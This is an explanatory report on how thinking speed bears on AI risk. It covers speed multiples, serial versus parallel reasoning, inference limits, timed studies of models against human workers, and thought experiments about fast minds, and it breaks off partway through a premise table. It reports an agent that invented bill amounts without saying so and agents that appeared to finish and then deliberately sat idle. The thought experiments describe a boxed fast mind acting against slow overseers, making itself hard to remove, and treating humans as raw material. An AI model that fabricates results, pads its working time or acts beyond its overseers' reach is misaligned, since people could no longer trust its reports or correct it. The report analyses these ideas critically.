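# Thinking speed and AI risk: human-level systems that run ten or a hundred times faster than people

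## What it means for an AI to be faster than a person

An artificial intelligence can differ from a human thinker in how well it reasons, how many copies of it run at once, and how fast it thinks. People who study AI risk have long disagreed about how much speed matters by itself. Suppose two AI systems, given the same problem, take the same steps, make the same mistakes and reach the same answer, but one runs a hundred times faster. The slower system needs a week, about as long as a competent person working round the clock, while the faster one finishes in about an hour and forty minutes. Should the people who build, test and regulate such systems treat the faster one as a different kind of danger?

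One view is that they should not, because any flaw in the slow system is also in the fast one, and the fast one can't solve any problem that the slow one couldn't solve given time. The opposite view is that the time itself matters, because people can use it to intervene. If a task takes a week, somebody can look at the half-finished work, ask a colleague and stop the machine. A system a hundred times faster finishes the same task in an hour and forty minutes, possibly while that person is in a meeting.

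### Human-level ability and the speed multiple

In the rest of this report, human-level AI means a system that does most intellectual work about as well as a competent person, regardless of speed. Some other definitions include speed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a way to score progress towards artificial general intelligence, assigns ten percentage points to abilities such as reading speed, writing speed and reaction time. A system earns each point by meeting or beating a human baseline. It gets nothing extra for beating the baseline by a factor of a hundred, so the two systems above would score the same on this part of the test.

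The speed multiple is how many times faster than a person a system completes the same thinking at the same quality. It is based on the time taken to finish a task, which can differ from the pace of writing or "thinking". In *Takeoff Forecast*, a set of estimates about AI systems that do AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) call a system 30 times faster when its tasks take a thirtieth of the time, whether or not it writes or "thinks" at 30 times human pace. For example, a system that produces words a hundred times faster than a person but needs ten times as many words to reach an equally good answer has a speed multiple of ten.

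Marcus Hutter, a theorist of machine intelligence, asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether the faster of two otherwise identical systems is also more intelligent. His answer depends on whether time is measured by the outside world's clock or the agent's own. By the outside world's clock, speeding up an agent improves its decisions because it puts more thought into each. By the agent's own clock, the world appears to slow down. The agent has more time to think about every event but receives less new information per unit of thinking, so its decisions become better reasoned but less informed.

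Subjective time is the amount of thinking a system does in a given period of calendar time, measured by how long a person would need to do it. A system running at 10x does ten subjective years of thinking in a calendar year, and one running at 100x does a hundred.

A machine can also work every hour of the week. A week has 168 hours and a standard working week has 40, so a machine running nonstop at human speed would do 4.2 human working weeks of thinking per calendar week. At 10x speed it would do 42, and at 100x it would do 420.

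| Calendar time | Human pace, never stopping | 10x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 1 working hour | 10 working hours | 2.5 working weeks |
| One night, 5 pm to 9 am | 2 working days | 4 working weeks | 40 working weeks |
| One week | 4.2 working weeks | 42 working weeks | 420 working weeks |
| One year | 4.2 working years | 42 working years | 420 working years |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the machine always has something useful to think about and never sits idle waiting for a result. They also combine two advantages, speed and stamina. The working time in the left-hand column comes entirely from stamina, so a system that thought no faster than a person would have it too.

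### One fast mind or a hundred slow ones

In one day, a hundred copies of a human-level system running at human pace do a hundred days' worth of human thinking. One copy running at 100 times human pace does the same amount. For some work only the total matters, but for other work the two differ greatly.

Serial speed is how fast one chain of dependent reasoning steps runs. Parallel copies are many instances of one system working at the same time. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses Sudoku to show the difference. A solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to work through a long chain in order. A stack of easy puzzles can require the same total computation as a single hard one, but extra processors speed up only the stack.

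Liu and colleagues take their formal definition of a parallel problem from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. The definition uses networks of logic gates. A network's width is the number of operations that happen at the same time, and its depth is the number that must happen one after another. A problem counts as parallel if it can be solved by a network whose width grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and whose depth grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of that size. All other problems are inherently serial. One of their examples is predicting where a crowd of colliding particles will end up. In general, the only way to know the positions after the thousandth collision is to work through the ones before it. It is widely believed, though nobody has proved, that some problems a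 computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial. The classification also concerns the worst case, so parallel computation may still work well for many practical instances or for finding good approximate answers.

Running extra copies can be a poor substitute for a longer chain of reasoning. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that a reader can check by hand. Take two separate paths, each made of *L* links, with the labels on all the points scrambled. A solver starts at one end of one path and has to say which of two marked points lies at the other end. All it can do is look up which points are next to a given point. *L* − 1 lookups are always enough to find the answer. A solver that makes no more than (*L* − 2)/2 lookups is right with probability exactly one half, the same as guessing, and so is a majority vote among a hundred such solvers.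 On a harder layout, with a choice of routes at every junction, the number of short attempts needed to match one long one grows exponentially with the number of junctions. The proof simplifies by treating a language model's written reasoning as a series of such lookups, but experiments with trained models showed the same pattern.

The hundred solvers fail because they work alone. If they could talk, each could trace a different stretch of path and the group could join the stretches. A fair comparison therefore has to let the copies cooperate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison between single AI agents and teams of agents, giving both the same tools and the same overall budget of steps. On financial analysis, where team members can study different sources at once, the average score rose 80.8 percent, from 0.349 for a single agent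 to 0.631 for a team under a coordinator. On a planning task set in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than the single agent.

The records of those runs show why. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted it, in three turns. A team split the job into researching the recipe, checking an inventory that every member could already see, and crafting. Only the crafting was necessary, and messages about the other two tasks used up the budget. The fixed budget explains part of the loss, since each team member had fewer steps. An organisation with plenty of computing power would lose less, but it would not finish the wall any sooner.

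Running more copies also can't reduce the elapsed time below a certain minimum. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a system that tries many solutions to a contest problem at once and then picks the best. On a large enough cluster, the whole process takes very slightly longer than the longest single attempt. A thousand more machines would let the system try more solutions, but only higher serial speed would make it finish sooner.

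A longer chain of reasoning does not always beat several separate attempts. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) compared the two approaches on school and competition mathematics, giving each the same total of 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). Separate attempts gave about 22 percent better accuracy than one attempt that the experimenters kept prolonging by telling the model to wait and think more. The models were small, though, and a model pushed past its natural stopping point may have nothing to add. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) offers a more general explanation, that models revising their own answers tend to return to the same few answers instead of exploring. But sequential reasoning did far better than voting among parallel answers in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), which tested long step-by-step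 execution, where an early mistake spoils everything after it.

All of these experiments vary the length of the reasoning chain but not its speed. A faster system can finish a longer chain before a deadline. This helps most on tasks that benefit most from a long chain, and little on tasks where a batch of short attempts would have been enough.

Arguments about AI often blur the difference between running a system faster and running more copies of it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI researchers could spend the equivalent of a million years learning a field of mathematics discovered five years ago, and could work on one problem for thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. At 100x, five calendar years amount to 500 subjective years. Reaching a million would take either a speed of 200,000x or a great many copies whose learning is pooled into one system, which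 is at least conceivable. Pooling does not help with the consecutive lifetimes, because those require serial speed. At 100x, a thousand lifetimes of 80 years each would take 800 calendar years.

Other writers treat speed and the number of copies separately. Jacob Steinhardt's 2023 forecast *What will GPT-2030 look like?* describes a hypothetical future model that works five times as fast as a person, or 125 times as fast at a higher computing cost. Steinhardt separately estimates that the developer would have enough computing power to run copies that do 1.8 million years of human work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, also lists speed as a separate property in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. What he calls powerful AI is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner, runs as millions of copies, and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Because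 his system has all three properties, his conclusions about its dangers do not directly apply to a system that has only the speed.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard vocabulary for these differences in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a 2009 essay for Edge, he had defined a superintelligence as a mind of general ability that does far better than the most gifted people at every kind of thinking that matters. In the book, he distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's entry *Speed superintelligence* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together, and it does best on tasks that break into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and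 thinks far better; Bostrom compares the gap to the one between people and other animals.

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, used a baking analogy in her notes, *Superintelligence 5*. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. She also doubted that the collective form has many advantages of its own. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one person. So a fast mind should manage whatever a comparable group can, without needing to communicate. She made an exception for the benefit a group gets from combining people with different knowledge and approaches. Copies of one AI system, which start with the same knowledge, would have less of this advantage than a human team.

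The fast system from the opening case is a speed superintelligence, the first of Bostrom's three forms. A system can therefore be human-level in the quality of its thought and still be a superintelligence because of its speed alone. How much faster it must be is an open question, and 10x is a less obvious case than 100x. Bostrom also argued that each form could eventually build the others, so all three have the same indirect reach, though they differ in what they can do directly.

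### Thinking speed and takeoff speed

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability caused by each generation of AI designing a more capable one. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in the 1960s. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, and its speed is measured by how much calendar time it takes. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days.

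"Fast" can refer to a speed multiple, which describes a system at a given moment, or to takeoff speed, which describes how quickly systems improve. People easily confuse the two because one may help to cause the other. A system running at 100x that was no good at designing AI would not produce a takeoff, and even a fast and capable designer might not produce a quick one. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace reports the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would soon run into slower processes and leave the overall pace of progress not much higher.

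In Kokotajlo and Lifland's April 2025 forecast, a "superhuman coder" finishes coding tasks 30 times faster than a company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human researchers. They estimate that such a system would make AI software progress only about five times faster, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to choose among them. Their median estimate for the time from superhuman coder to superintelligence was about a year. They published a revised model that December, but the distinction between task speed, number of copies and overall pace of progress does not depend on the particular estimates.

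Systems that think at human speed could also bring about a takeoff within months if there were enough of them, or if one good idea made their successors much more capable. A takeoff that seems abrupt to people may not seem abrupt to the systems taking part in it, because at 100 times human speed, a one-month takeoff would contain more than eight subjective years.

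## How much faster than people AI systems work now

The best-known estimate of AI's speed advantage comes from comparing hardware. A neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second. The ratio is ten million, and people warning about the danger of AI sometimes quote it as if AI thought that many times faster than people. Bostrom used a smaller figure in his essay for Edge, writing that an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one.

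### Why ten million is not a speed multiple

The division compares one part of a brain with one part of a computer. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections between them, all working at once. Suppose, as rough guesses, that each connection carries one signal a second on average and that a processor needs one tick to imitate one signal. A processor that handled the signals one at a time would then need 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, to get through one second of brain activity, even though its parts are ten million times faster than the brain's.

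AI chips avoid this problem by doing hundreds of thousands of operations on every tick. But a language model also needs many operations to produce each token, which is about three quarters of an English word. It does about two operations for each of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so a model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion operations per token.

At 150 tokens a second, a realistic rate for a model of that size, a chip goes through about 18 million clock cycles per word. A person speaking at an ordinary pace produces about two and a half words a second, so a neuron can fire at most 80 times per word. A clock cycle is ten million times shorter than the minimum time between a neuron's firings, but the chip uses more than 200,000 cycles for each time a neuron could fire while producing a word. The model therefore produces words only about 45 times as fast as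 a person speaks, and this comparison doesn't measure the quality of the words.

### What limits the rate of writing

A language model writes one token at a time. It processes the text so far, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It normally can't start on a token until it has the previous one, so its writing speed depends on how quickly it can do these steps in sequence. Reading is easier to speed up because the whole prompt is available from the start, so the model can process many of its tokens in parallel.

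Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains that moving data often limits a model's writing speed more than arithmetic does. For every token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. A model with 8 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 billion bytes. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so fetching the weights takes nearly 5 milliseconds. At one fetch per token, the model can't write more than about 210 tokens a second on a single H100, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

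Once the chip has fetched the weights, it can use them to work out the next token in many separate conversations, so companies process many users' conversations together. On an H100, about 300 conversations can share one reading of the weights before the arithmetic takes longer than the reading and everyone's text slows down. Sharing makes each token much cheaper, but it doesn't make any one conversation faster.

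Splitting the model across several chips does, because each chip then reads only part of the weights. The chips also have to combine their partial results several times in every layer of the model, though, and this takes longer the more chips there are. In Erdil's simplified account, the time per token is

*t* = *W* / (*N* × *B*) + 2*h* × *L* × *r* × (√*N* − 1)

where *W* is the size of the weights in bytes, *N* the number of chips, *B* the bytes each chip reads per second, *L* the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer and *h* the delay in passing a message from one chip to the next. Adding chips shrinks the first term and increases the second.

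Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and 80 layers. With two bytes per weight, four exchanges per layer and a delay of one microsecond, the formula gives a top rate of about 240 tokens a second, reached with about 26 H100s. With 100 chips the rate would fall to about 160. The formula leaves out many details, but it explains why a company can't get a hundredfold increase in serial speed by buying a hundred times as many chips, though it can use them to run far more copies of the model.

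Actual rates were in the same range. According to 2024 figures that Erdil cites, the fastest provider using NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second and the much smaller Llama 3 8B at about 400. Both models are old, and newer chips read memory faster, so these numbers are useful mainly as a guide to scale.

The simplest way to get a higher rate is to use a smaller model, though this usually lowers quality. Another is to use chips of a different design, such as Groq's, which hold weights in a small, very fast memory on the chip itself, though a large model needs a great many of them. A third is drafting ahead, in which a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. One reading of the large model's weights can then yield several tokens. This helps most with predictable text,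 where the small model usually guesses right.

### From tokens to a speed multiple

People speak English at about 150 words a minute, read it silently at about 240 and type it at about 40. A model writing 150 tokens a second produces about 6,750 words a minute, which is 45 times speaking pace, 28 times reading pace and nearly 170 times typing pace. These ratios don't measure how much faster the model works than a person, partly because a person solving a hard problem spends most of the time not typing.

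Suppose a specialist needs an hour to answer a question, and a model reaches an equally good answer after writing 30,000 tokens, nearly all of them reasoning. At 150 tokens a second, this takes the model 200 seconds, so it is 18 times as fast as the specialist. If it needed 300,000 tokens, it would take 33 minutes and be less than twice as fast. Errors also reduce the advantage. If the model needs 30,000 tokens per answer but half its answers are wrong, it will need two attempts on average, which makes it 9 times as fast if someone can spot the wrong answers instantly. If spotting them takes an hour, the model has no speed advantage.

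The number of tokens, the number of attempts and the checking time all vary by task, so researchers have to time systems on real tasks.

### Timed comparisons with human workers

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest comparisons, is an OpenAI study of tasks collected from experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the models and a human expert. The experts reported taking 404 minutes per task on average. GPT-5 ran for about four and a half minutes, one ninetieth as long.

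| Model | Share of work rated better than the expert's | Speed on model running time alone | Speed with one try, then redoing failures by hand | Speed with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 0.46x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 1.28x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 1.39x |

The 90x is not a speed multiple either, because the quality was not the same. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's in only 39 percent of comparisons. The better models in this group were also slower. GPT-4o finished 327 times faster than the experts, but its work was better than theirs only one time in eight.

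The last two columns estimate how much time an expert would save by using the model. In the one-try version, the expert asks the model for the work, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. For GPT-5, the model takes 4.5 minutes, the review takes 109 on average, and redoing the failures adds 61 percent of the 404 minutes the task takes by hand, for an expected total of about 360 minutes. The speedup is 404 divided by 360, or 1.12. In the version with repeated tries, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

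With these numbers, making GPT-5 faster would hardly help. If it finished instantly, the one-try figure would rise from 1.12 to 1.14. If its speed stayed the same and the expert still reviewed its work in full but could accept all of it, the figure would be about 3.6.

The calculation understates the models' advantage in some ways. It counts no time for reviewing the human expert's work, which an employer would often review too, and it assumes that the expert discards any model output that falls short. When graders looked again at a sample of GPT-5's losing work, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the human version. In other ways the calculation overstates the advantage. It leaves out the harm from disastrous mistakes, which made up about 3 percent of the failures. The models also received full written instructions, whereas in an ordinary job somebody has to spend time finding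 out what the task is. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length.

The human times are uncertain too, because the experts reported their own times. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test built from work in consulting, banking and law, gives an idea of the likely error. Experts estimated that 96 of its tasks would take an average of 1.70 hours, but other experts who then did them took an average of 1.37 hours. If the GDPval times were too long by the same proportion, the 90x figure would fall to about 73x.

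*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) timed people and AI agents on the same 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's web page. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a series of actions. Three qualified freelancers and four agent setups attempted each task. On tasks that both people and agents completed successfully, the agents took 88.3 percent less time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast.

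This comes closer to a true speed multiple, because it leaves out failed work. But it applies only to tasks the agents could do, and their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the human workers'. Some failures were hard to see. One agent couldn't read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Because this can happen, an employer also has to check work that looks successful.

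Much of the agents' advantage came from writing programs for nearly everything, including design work, while people mostly clicked through menus and windows. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools, so not all the human times were unaided. Compared with people who used no AI, those who used it for a single step worked 24.3 percent faster, and those who handed over the entire task worked 17.7 percent slower. The slowdown came partly from time spent checking and correcting the results, though the people who handed over the entire task may also have been less skilled to begin with.

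The agents in that study used models that are now more than a year old. Later models fail less often, so there is less work to redo, and their speed can be compared with people's on more kinds of task.

### The Bun port

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents certain memory errors. The project took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this is a company's account of its own product.

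He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the job by hand. The project took eleven days, which is about 33 times shorter. But it had up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, 21 times as many workers, and they could work around the clock, for about 4.4 times as many hours as someone who works 2,000 hours a year. If 64 copies had worked throughout at an engineer's pace, the job would have been about 93 times shorter instead of 33, so each copy worked at roughly a third of an engineer's pace.

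That estimate is rough. Sumner's year is a guess, and 64 was the number of copies at the peak. If the average was 32, each copy would have worked at about 70 percent of an engineer's pace. Many of the copies were also checking each other's work. To fix compiler errors, for example, they worked in groups of four, where one made a fix, two looked for faults in it and one applied the corrections. Still, the calculation gives no reason to think that a single copy worked faster overall than an engineer would have. The job took 11 days mainly because many copies worked in parallel and without rest.

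The 64 copies wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, or about 11 a second each. This is far below the 150 a second at which a provider could serve a large model in 2024. The copies probably spent much of the time reading, running commands and waiting. At one point, a single slow search command blocked the machine's disk for minutes.

Speed was much more visible in the first draft. At the peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, or about 20 lines each, faster than most people could type. Less than two days after the first recorded change, they had translated all the files. None of the code worked yet, and the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. They spent most of the remaining time fixing those errors and getting the tests to pass.

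The project could go so fast largely because of those tests. Bun already had an automatic test suite with more than a million checks that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. The next round of fixes could start without anyone first reading a million new lines. Sumner did read parts of the code, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the process and correcting it. In the GDPval tasks, by contrast, an expert needed nearly two hours to review each piece of work. The tests did not catch everything, and Sumner lists 19 faults that the port introduced and his team has since fixed.

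Finishing quickly also made the job smaller. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how such projects usually overrun. A team plans for nine months, but its colleagues keep adding features to the old version, and the team has to add those too. With luck it finishes after about 18 months. The old version has little time to change in 11 days. This benefit comes from the short calendar time, so it would be the same whether one very fast system or 64 slower ones had done the work.

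### What METR's time horizon measures

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by the research organisation METR, gives a well-known measure of AI progress based on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. People often mistake it for a measure of speed. Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the people needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) estimates a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a wide margin of error.

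Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), recorded how long successful people took, but for the AI agents it recorded only how often they succeeded. If Anthropic moved the same model to chips that ran it twice as fast, its speed multiple would roughly double on tasks that consist mostly of thinking, but its time horizon would barely change.

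METR also does not count a set of short tasks as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task. By that rule, the first stage of the Bun port, in which copies of Claude translated 1,448 files, was closer to many short tasks than to one year-long task. Getting the parts to work together was harder to divide.

METR says only that agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It gives no exact times because these depend heavily on which company runs the model and how the tester sets up the agent. Agents are faster partly because they write code faster, but they also take fewer steps, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Some of their apparent speed therefore comes from knowing more. The human times may also be somewhat long, because the people METR timed lack the background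 that a regular employee would have.

Timing an agent can also mislead because some agents take as long as the user asks them to. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents 222 tasks and told them how long to work on each, from about a minute to 60 hours. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Claude Fable 5.1 worked 1.9 times longer on the same task, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 12.1 times longer. Not all of that extra time was work, since in 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers examined, the agent appeared to finish and then deliberately sat idle. Dividing a human's time by Astra's would therefore give a very different speed multiple depending on the instruction, even with the same model and chips.

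Differences between kinds of task are larger still. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software work, partly because the models were poor at making out what was on the screen. For making coffee in the real world, it put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about two minutes. A system has no speed multiple for a task it can't do. The same system may write a page of text a hundred times faster than a person, finish an office task eight times faster, and slow its user down on a third task because somebody has to check the result and redo the work. An average of these speeds would not describe its performance on any of the three tasks.

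## The slow aliens and other thought experiments about speed

Timed comparisons describe existing systems, whose speed varies widely from task to task. Arguments about future systems often start with an imagined mind that is much faster than the people around it at everything. A few of these thought experiments recur. They are vivid, but most also give the fast mind other advantages, which makes it harder to see how much speed contributes.

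### Yudkowsky's slow aliens

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligent AI, presented a well-known version in episode #368 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 30 March 2023. He asked Fridman to imagine being a human made of code, in a box on the computers of an alien civilisation. The aliens are "really, really slow", and they do something Fridman finds appalling, such as factory farming. Yudkowsky asked what Fridman would do about it. He later added to the scenario as many minds as the job needs, all as able as John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found game theory and computer science.

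In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the listener already has a motive and has to come up with the plan himself. The usual question is instead what a machine would want and how it would get it, which a sceptic can answer by saying that machines don't want anything. Fridman was slow to engage with the exercise, and Yudkowsky had to lead him back to the question several times.

Because the aliens are slow, the listener has time during a single sentence to think about what it means, draft several replies and pick the best. If the aliens thought as fast as he does, he would be an ordinary prisoner, and a prisoner who disapproves of how the guards treat animals doesn't normally worry anyone.

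A fast person still has one person's knowledge and blind spots, though. A person made of code can make copies, which can work on different parts of a problem at the same time. Copies also make the listener hard to get rid of, since the aliens would have to find every one. Copies would provide both benefits even if they thought no faster than the aliens.

The conflict comes from the aliens' factory farms. If the listener approved of everything the aliens did, he could think a million times faster than they do and never give them any trouble. Many people share the motive Yudkowsky picked, so the fast mind doesn't have to be cruel or mad. But to the aliens, a program on their own computers is trying to overrule them about how they get their food.

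The listener also needs some way to act. His box sits on the aliens' computers, so his thoughts can have effects outside it. If the machine had no connection to anything and nobody read its output, he could think a great deal but not affect anything outside the machine.

Adding the von Neumanns increases both the number of minds and their quality. Yudkowsky gave figures for a similar case in a question-and-answer session for another podcast, Bankless. The *Transcript* describes a civilisation of a billion von Neumanns who think at 10,000 times human speed. It would do ten trillion years of thinking per calendar year, a hundred billion times as much as one mind at 100x. Higher speed accounts for a factor of 100 in that difference, and the number of minds accounts for the remaining factor of a billion. The calculation does not account for the quality of the minds.

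### Critch's station platform

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, reversed the view in a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong. Over about twelve years of conversations, he had found that people often ask for a single story of how AI could go wrong. When they hear one, they think of a way to prevent that scenario and go back to believing there is no risk, until they hear another.

So Critch now starts more generally, with the ten-million-to-one speed ratio between transistors and brain cells. He then plays a slow-motion video, filmed from an arriving train, of people on a station platform who hardly move. He asks the listener to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world make decisions and act ten million times faster than people, so that they experience it as ten million years. The humans around them are nearly motionless, like plants, and the systems could use human bodies as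 raw material.

In this version the fast side is indifferent to the slow side rather than morally opposed to it, much as people have little regard for plants or insects. One reader of the post doubted that such a system would want people for their atoms, since carbon is easier to get elsewhere and people would be the only beings known to have created a superintelligence. But an indifferent system probably wouldn't distinguish between a person and the concrete wall behind them.

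The comparison with plants also relies on more than speed. Flies react faster than people do, but people have no more regard for flies than for weeds, and people protect some very slow things, such as old oak trees. People treat plants as they do mostly because they think plants have no minds, or none that matter, and a slow human still has a mind.

Critch reports trying the argument on about 30 people and showing the video to about half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison with plants. Those who saw the video seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about what could go wrong.

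This is an anecdote, although comparing two groups makes it look a little like an experiment. Critch doesn't say how he decided who saw the video, so he may have shown it to people who already seemed interested. He held the conversations himself, knew who had seen it, and judged by impression how thoughtful they were. The video also interrupted the conversation for half a minute, and a silent pause might have worked just as well.

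The groups were also small. Suppose he had counted and found that ten of 15 viewers became more thoughtful, compared with six of 15 non-viewers. Even if the video had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in four. A proper test would randomly assign people to watch the video or take a pause of the same length, and have someone who didn't know who was in which group rate the conversations. It would also check whether people's beliefs became more accurate, since a vivid video could make people more worried without making their beliefs more accurate.

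The video's speed is also in doubt. Critch's readers understood it to be slowed 100 times, but one of them found that Adam Magyar, who made the video, reportedly filmed at 1,300 frames a second. The file plays at 50, which would make it 26 times slower than life. The reader also checked the train, which takes about 120 seconds to stop in the video. If the video were slowed 100 times, the real train would have stopped in about 1.2 seconds, which seems too quick, whereas a slowdown of 26 times gives about 4.6 seconds.

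The lower figure doesn't weaken the argument much. A slowdown of 26 times falls between 10x and 100x, so the video gives a fair idea of how people would look to a system in that range. It is a very poor guide to a slowdown of ten million times. At that speed, two minutes of video would cover 12 millionths of a second of real time, and a half-second step along the platform would last 58 days.

### Bostrom's teacup

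Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes an older thought experiment from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain on a computer, that runs at 10,000 times human speed. When a friend drops a teacup, it seems to the emulation to fall towards the carpet for several hours, while the friend's body slowly comes to look like "a frozen oops". In that time the emulation can order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap.

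A cup dropped from a height of one metre takes about 0.45 seconds to land, which is 75 minutes for a mind running at 10,000x. A fall of "several hours" would require a higher drop, such as from an upstairs window. In 75 minutes the mind could still read the papers, if they are short, and take a short nap. But if the shop's web page takes half a second to load, the mind waits 83 minutes for it, so it can't order the replacement before the cup lands.

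| Speed | Time the cup seems to take | What the mind could read meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1x | 0.45 seconds | One or two words |
| 10x | 4.5 seconds | One sentence |
| 100x | 45 seconds | About 180 words |
| 10,000x | 75 minutes | About 18,000 words |

At 100x the mind could consider how to catch the cup, but it would still need a hand that could get there in time.

Bostrom adds that a mind at 10,000x could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times human speed it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. At 100x, reading an 80,000-word book would take a little over three minutes. A thesis that takes a student four years of full-time work, or about 8,000 hours, would take 80 hours if the work were all thinking. At 10x, the thesis would take about a month. These are still large advantages, but a supervisor would have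 time to check on the thesis before it was finished.

### That Alien Message

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) makes all of humanity the fast thinkers. Its people have an average IQ of 140 on today's scale, and a potential Einstein is one in a thousand instead of one in a million. One day the stars begin to change in brightness, one at a time. The changes turn out to encode pictures, which arrive years apart, and the people use them to work out the physics of another universe. Eventually they realise that their own world is a simulation run by slower, less clever aliens who could switch it off.

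In a later video adaptation, which Yudkowsky reviewed, humanity works for a million years while barely three hours pass for the aliens, so people are about three billion times faster. The forty years they spend on the first few pictures take less than half a second of alien time. In the same three hours, a system running at 100 times human speed would do 300 hours of thinking, or seven and a half working weeks. It would need 10,000 years to do a million years of thinking.

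The people in the story also have the advantage of numbers, since a whole planet works on the problem. They are smarter too, because in the adaptation the cleverest aliens are about as clever as an average college student. One critic pointed out that the people also have a universe of their own, where they can build as many computers as they like and run physics experiments, whereas an AI has only the machines that people give it. The same critic objected that the aliens have never dealt with anything like this before. AI developers will have worked with many weaker systems first, and some of those may misbehave badly enough to put people on guard.

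A few pictures could in principle rule out a vast number of possibilities. Each bit of information can at most halve the number that remain, and the first four pictures in the adaptation contain nearly 17 million bits. But the critic thought the story went too far when its people worked out how the aliens reproduce from footage of them handling a rock, because too many kinds of biology would fit the same footage.

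The critic seems right here. The limit of one halving per bit is only an upper bound on what the pictures could reveal, and they may contain almost nothing about reproduction. As Hutter's analysis implies, more time to think wouldn't add to that evidence. Defenders of the story reply that a real AI wouldn't start with a few pictures, because it would have most of what people have written. This is a better case for the AI, but it no longer shows that a fast mind can manage with very little information.

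### The shared argument, premise by premise

Bostrom's passage makes only two claims, that the mind thinks competently and that it thinks very fast, and nothing dangerous happens in it except to the cup. The other thought experiments go on to a conflict that the fast side wins. Their common argument looks roughly like this:

| | Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system reasons at least as well as a competent person. | Quality of thought |
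| 2 | It completes the same thinking many times faster than people do. | Speed alone |
| 3 | Between one human action and the next, it can work through far more possible moves than people can. | Speed, given competent reasoning |
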